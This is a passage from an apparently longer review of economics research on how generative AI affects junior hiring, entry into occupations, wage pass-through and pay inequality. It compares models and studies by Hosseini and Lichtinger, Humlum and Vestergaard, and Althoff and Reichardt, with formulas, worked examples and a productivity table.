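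This explains how junior hiring could fall even though AI helps juniors most, but it doesn't show that hiring has fallen. Of the two studies that compare firms, only the American one, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, found a fall in junior employment linked to adoption. The results may differ partly because of how adoption was measured. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer it from job advertisements that mention generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures ordinary use of chatbots. A firm that advertises for someone to build AI into its operations is probably reorganising work, whereas an employer that encourages chatbots may be doing little more than permitting them. An experiment could settle part of this by giving a tool to randomly chosen firms or departments and letting managers change who does what and whom they hire.

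### When more people can do the job

Pay depends on how many people can do a job as well as on how much each of them produces. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model this with a threshold of expertise for each occupation, below which nobody can do the work. AI saves time, which raises demand for the occupation's workers. It also lowers the threshold, which lets more people in. For small changes, their model gives:

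change in log pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × t − n] / (σ + ε)

Here t is the share of working time that AI saves, and n is the proportional increase in the number of workers that newly qualified people would cause if pay did not change. The elasticity σ now measures how readily customers switch between the products of different occupations when prices change, and ε measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay.

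Suppose σ is 5, the value Hosseini and Lichtinger use, ε is 1, and AI saves 10 per cent of working time. Pay rises by about 3.3 log points if newly qualified people would raise the number of workers by 20 per cent, but falls by about 3.3 if they would raise it by 60 per cent. Output per worker rises by about 11 per cent in both cases. An experiment would measure this increase but miss the effect of the entrants, because it holds fixed who does the job.

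To estimate how AI affects entry into occupations, Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks, first without AI and then with an AI assistant. They converted the ratings into months of training and dropped the tasks AI could do almost entirely. They estimated that AI raised the share of the American workforce qualified for the average occupation by 11 percentage points. The ratings describe AI's potential effect, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that they are hard to validate.

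The ratings differ greatly between jobs with similar exposure scores. Aerospace engineers and university teaching assistants both have about 30 per cent of their tasks exposed. For teaching assistants, AI can take over relatively expert work such as grading, and many people have almost enough training for the remaining tasks, so the share of the workforce qualified for the job rises by nearly 30 percentage points. For engineers, AI takes over documentation and record-keeping, which leaves the harder tasks. Few people are close to qualifying for those, so the qualified share barely rises.

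Hosseini and Lichtinger then simulate pay across all occupations. The variance of log pay between occupations, a measure of inequality, starts at 0.201. It falls to 0.187 if AI only lowers the thresholds and rises to 0.253 if AI only saves time. With both effects it is 0.230, so inequality between occupations grows. Time savings are largest in expert jobs, and new entrants do little to hold down pay at the very top because few people are near those thresholds.

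Some evidence from outside the model supports the effect of entry. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required but not where it lowered it. They also cite work by de Souza, who found that AI in Brazilian production settings increased employment of young and low-skilled workers. In a study of Beijing, He and colleagues offer crowding as a related explanation for lower advertised pay, and estimate that exposure was associated with lower pay where competition for jobs was fiercer. That estimate comes from the same data as their result on education and has the same weaknesses.

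Workers can also be slow to enter new occupations. In a version of the model where people must retrain to change occupation, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. This alone eventually lowers pay inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent, but only four-fifths of the fall happens within nine years, so pay records that end in 2026 would show only the start of it.

Studies of pay within occupations would miss most of the fall in pay that new entrants cause. If new entrants push down the price of bookkeeping, every bookkeeper earns less, but the pay gap between bookkeepers with and without a degree can stay the same. A comparison of graduates with non-graduates across occupations would include that fall in pay.

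### What employers keep

Even without new entrants, higher output may not raise pay. In their 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the lack of an effect on Danish earnings to small time savings, averaging 3 per cent, and to little of the gain reaching workers' wages (weak pass-through). In the later survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks in their job, so employers seem to get more work from them.

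Danish employers did not necessarily keep the whole gain. If users' output rose by the full 3 per cent, the upper limit of 2 per cent on the effect on earnings means workers could have received anything from none of the gain to two-thirds of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard list several reasons why pay might not follow output, including how firms set wages. A firm that introduces an AI tool may keep the return on its investment, whereas a worker who learned to use AI independently can take the skill to another employer. A chatbot may take over the most valuable part of a job, leaving the worker faster at work that is worth less. Some people may also enjoy using a chatbot enough to accept slightly lower pay.

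AI can substitute for expertise in output but complement it in pay, reversing the sign of the interaction, if employers pass on a larger share of the productivity gain to experts than to novices. Suppose AI raises novices' output by 20 per cent and experts' by 5 per cent. If the employer passes on a tenth of the gain to novices, who are easy to replace, and half to experts, who could leave, novices' pay rises by 2 per cent and experts' by 2.5 per cent.

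Levy Yeyati and his co-authors assume that any gap between what workers contribute and what they earn is proportionally the same for everyone in an occupation at a given time, whatever their schooling or experience. If experienced workers bargain better, part of the rise in the return to early experience could come from bargaining power rather than from AI making their judgement scarcer. Researchers can't test the assumption with survey records of pay because those records don't measure output.

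Pay may also change later than hiring, because a firm that needs fewer junior workers can stop recruiting at once but will rarely cut the pay of those it already has. A study of employment could therefore detect a fall in demand well before a study of pay.

### Exposure, use and timing

Exposure is a poor guide to who uses AI. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure alone accounts for 14 per cent of the differences in AI adoption between occupations. The paper's own index, which also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI, accounts for almost 60 per cent. The paper infers these costs from adoption, which probably overstates how much the index explains but doesn't affect the weak result for exposure. Exposure and the index give substantially different answers for about 30 per cent of workers.

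Exposure is a poor measure of AI use, which on its own would usually make exposure studies find weaker effects than studies of use. But the two designs also capture different effects. Suppose AI makes accounting cheaper, which lowers every accountant's pay by 3 per cent, but using it raises an accountant's pay by 1 per cent. Users' pay then falls by 2 per cent and non-users' by 3 per cent. Comparing users with non-users in the occupation gives an effect of +1 per cent. If half of accountants use AI, comparing the occupation with an unaffected one gives −2.5 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the effect of cheaper accounting.

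Young Danes' employment fell in exposed occupations, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. AI may not have caused the fall, or it may have affected all employers in those occupations, for example because firms that had not yet adopted it expected to and stopped hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention that such anticipation, and effects that spread through the whole market, are problems for studies that compare adopting firms with others. The two Danish comparisons cover the same period, so differences in country or period cannot explain why their results differ.

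In other comparisons, the dates of the data do matter. The Danish records end 18 months before the American payroll data do, and the gap for young workers kept widening in the American data. The studies also cover AI models of very different ability, and a better model can reverse an interaction even for the same workers.

Exposure studies also disagree with one another. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that the best-known ones find positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. It attributes the variation to how researchers calculate exposure scores, and adds that some studies look at firms and others at workers. An Equitable Growth working paper, based on a nationally representative American survey, now measures actual AI use by task, which researchers could use alongside exposure scores.

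### A model that joins the levels

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, try to fit tasks, occupations and pay into one model. Workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires some level of each. AI can change a task in three ways:

- **Augmentation:** everyone does the task faster.
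- **Automation:** software does the task without a person.
- **Simplification:** the task requires less skill.

A worker whose skill falls short of a task's requirement does it less well. For one skill, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, the loss is:

productivity relative to a qualified worker = exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The 0.044 estimate comes from the careers of a group of Americans surveyed since 1979. Because the formula squares the shortfall, a small reduction in the requirement helps the least qualified workers most. The table shows what happens when AI lowers the requirement by one step, the most common change in the moderate forecast of AI progress.

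| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 95.7% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 83.9% | 24.6% |

Experimenters usually find this levelling when people do the same task. In the model, people with less skill can also do jobs that used to be closed to them, so those occupations gain workers and their relative pay falls. Workers in the model learn from tasks somewhat above their current ability, so simpler tasks teach them less and average skill falls, especially verbal and technical skill.

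In the moderate forecast, once everyone has adjusted, the 90–10 ratio (pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th) falls by 24 per cent and average wages rise by 28 per cent. The ratio falls by 13 per cent with slow AI progress and by 33 per cent with rapid progress. Simplification accounts for the narrowing, and inequality would rise slightly without it. Augmentation raises average wages by 22 per cent and automation by 8 per cent, while simplification lowers them by 3 per cent because workers learn less. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs.

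These figures assume that everyone uses AI. Less educated workers use it less than others in the same occupation, so Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption, equal to 28 per cent of output for workers with the lowest ability to learn and 22 per cent for those with the highest. With this cost, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 per cent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on whether these costs persist.

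Radiology fits the prediction that when AI simplifies a job, employment rises and relative pay falls. Between 2016 and 2024, as American hospitals adopted AI for reading scans, the number of radiologists grew by 23.2 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for all workers, while their pay grew more slowly than average. The model forecasts a similar pattern for the wider group of health practitioners because AI simplifies their work. AI can automate all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, so the model predicts that their employment will fall sharply and their relative pay will change little.

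American job advertisements provide a broader check. Where the model predicts more simplification, the expertise employers ask for followed the same trend until 2022 as where it predicts less, then fell by 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026. The measure counts specialist words, so AI-written advertisements could also lower it.

### Where the model and the data still disagree

Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation has inequality between occupations rising, which conflicts with Althoff and Reichardt's forecast. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute this to time savings, which favour well-paid occupations in their data but are roughly even across occupations in Althoff and Reichardt's model. The elasticity σ probably explains part of the disagreement. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates, instead of 5. In the earlier example, with 10 per cent of time saved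 and 20 per cent more workers, pay rises by 3.3 log points when σ is 5 but falls by 5.6 when it is 1.57. If customers don't buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper, time savings do little to raise its providers' pay, and the downward pressure from new entrants outweighs the gain. The choice of σ matters at least as much as the ratings of what AI can do.

The model links gains on a task to pay across occupations, but it leaves out two of the other causes. It assumes competitive firms that pay workers what they contribute, so employers can't keep the gain. It also has no unemployment, so it can't represent a graduate who applies for jobs and gets no offers.

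The model's forecast is for an economy that has finished adjusting, while the payroll data cover the first three and a half years. If simplification were already the main force, we might expect employers to hire more beginners in many exposed jobs, but they have hired fewer. Slow adjustment could explain this, but the model can't show whether hiring of beginners will recover, because it models careers only from age 25 and most workers in the payroll study's youngest group are younger.
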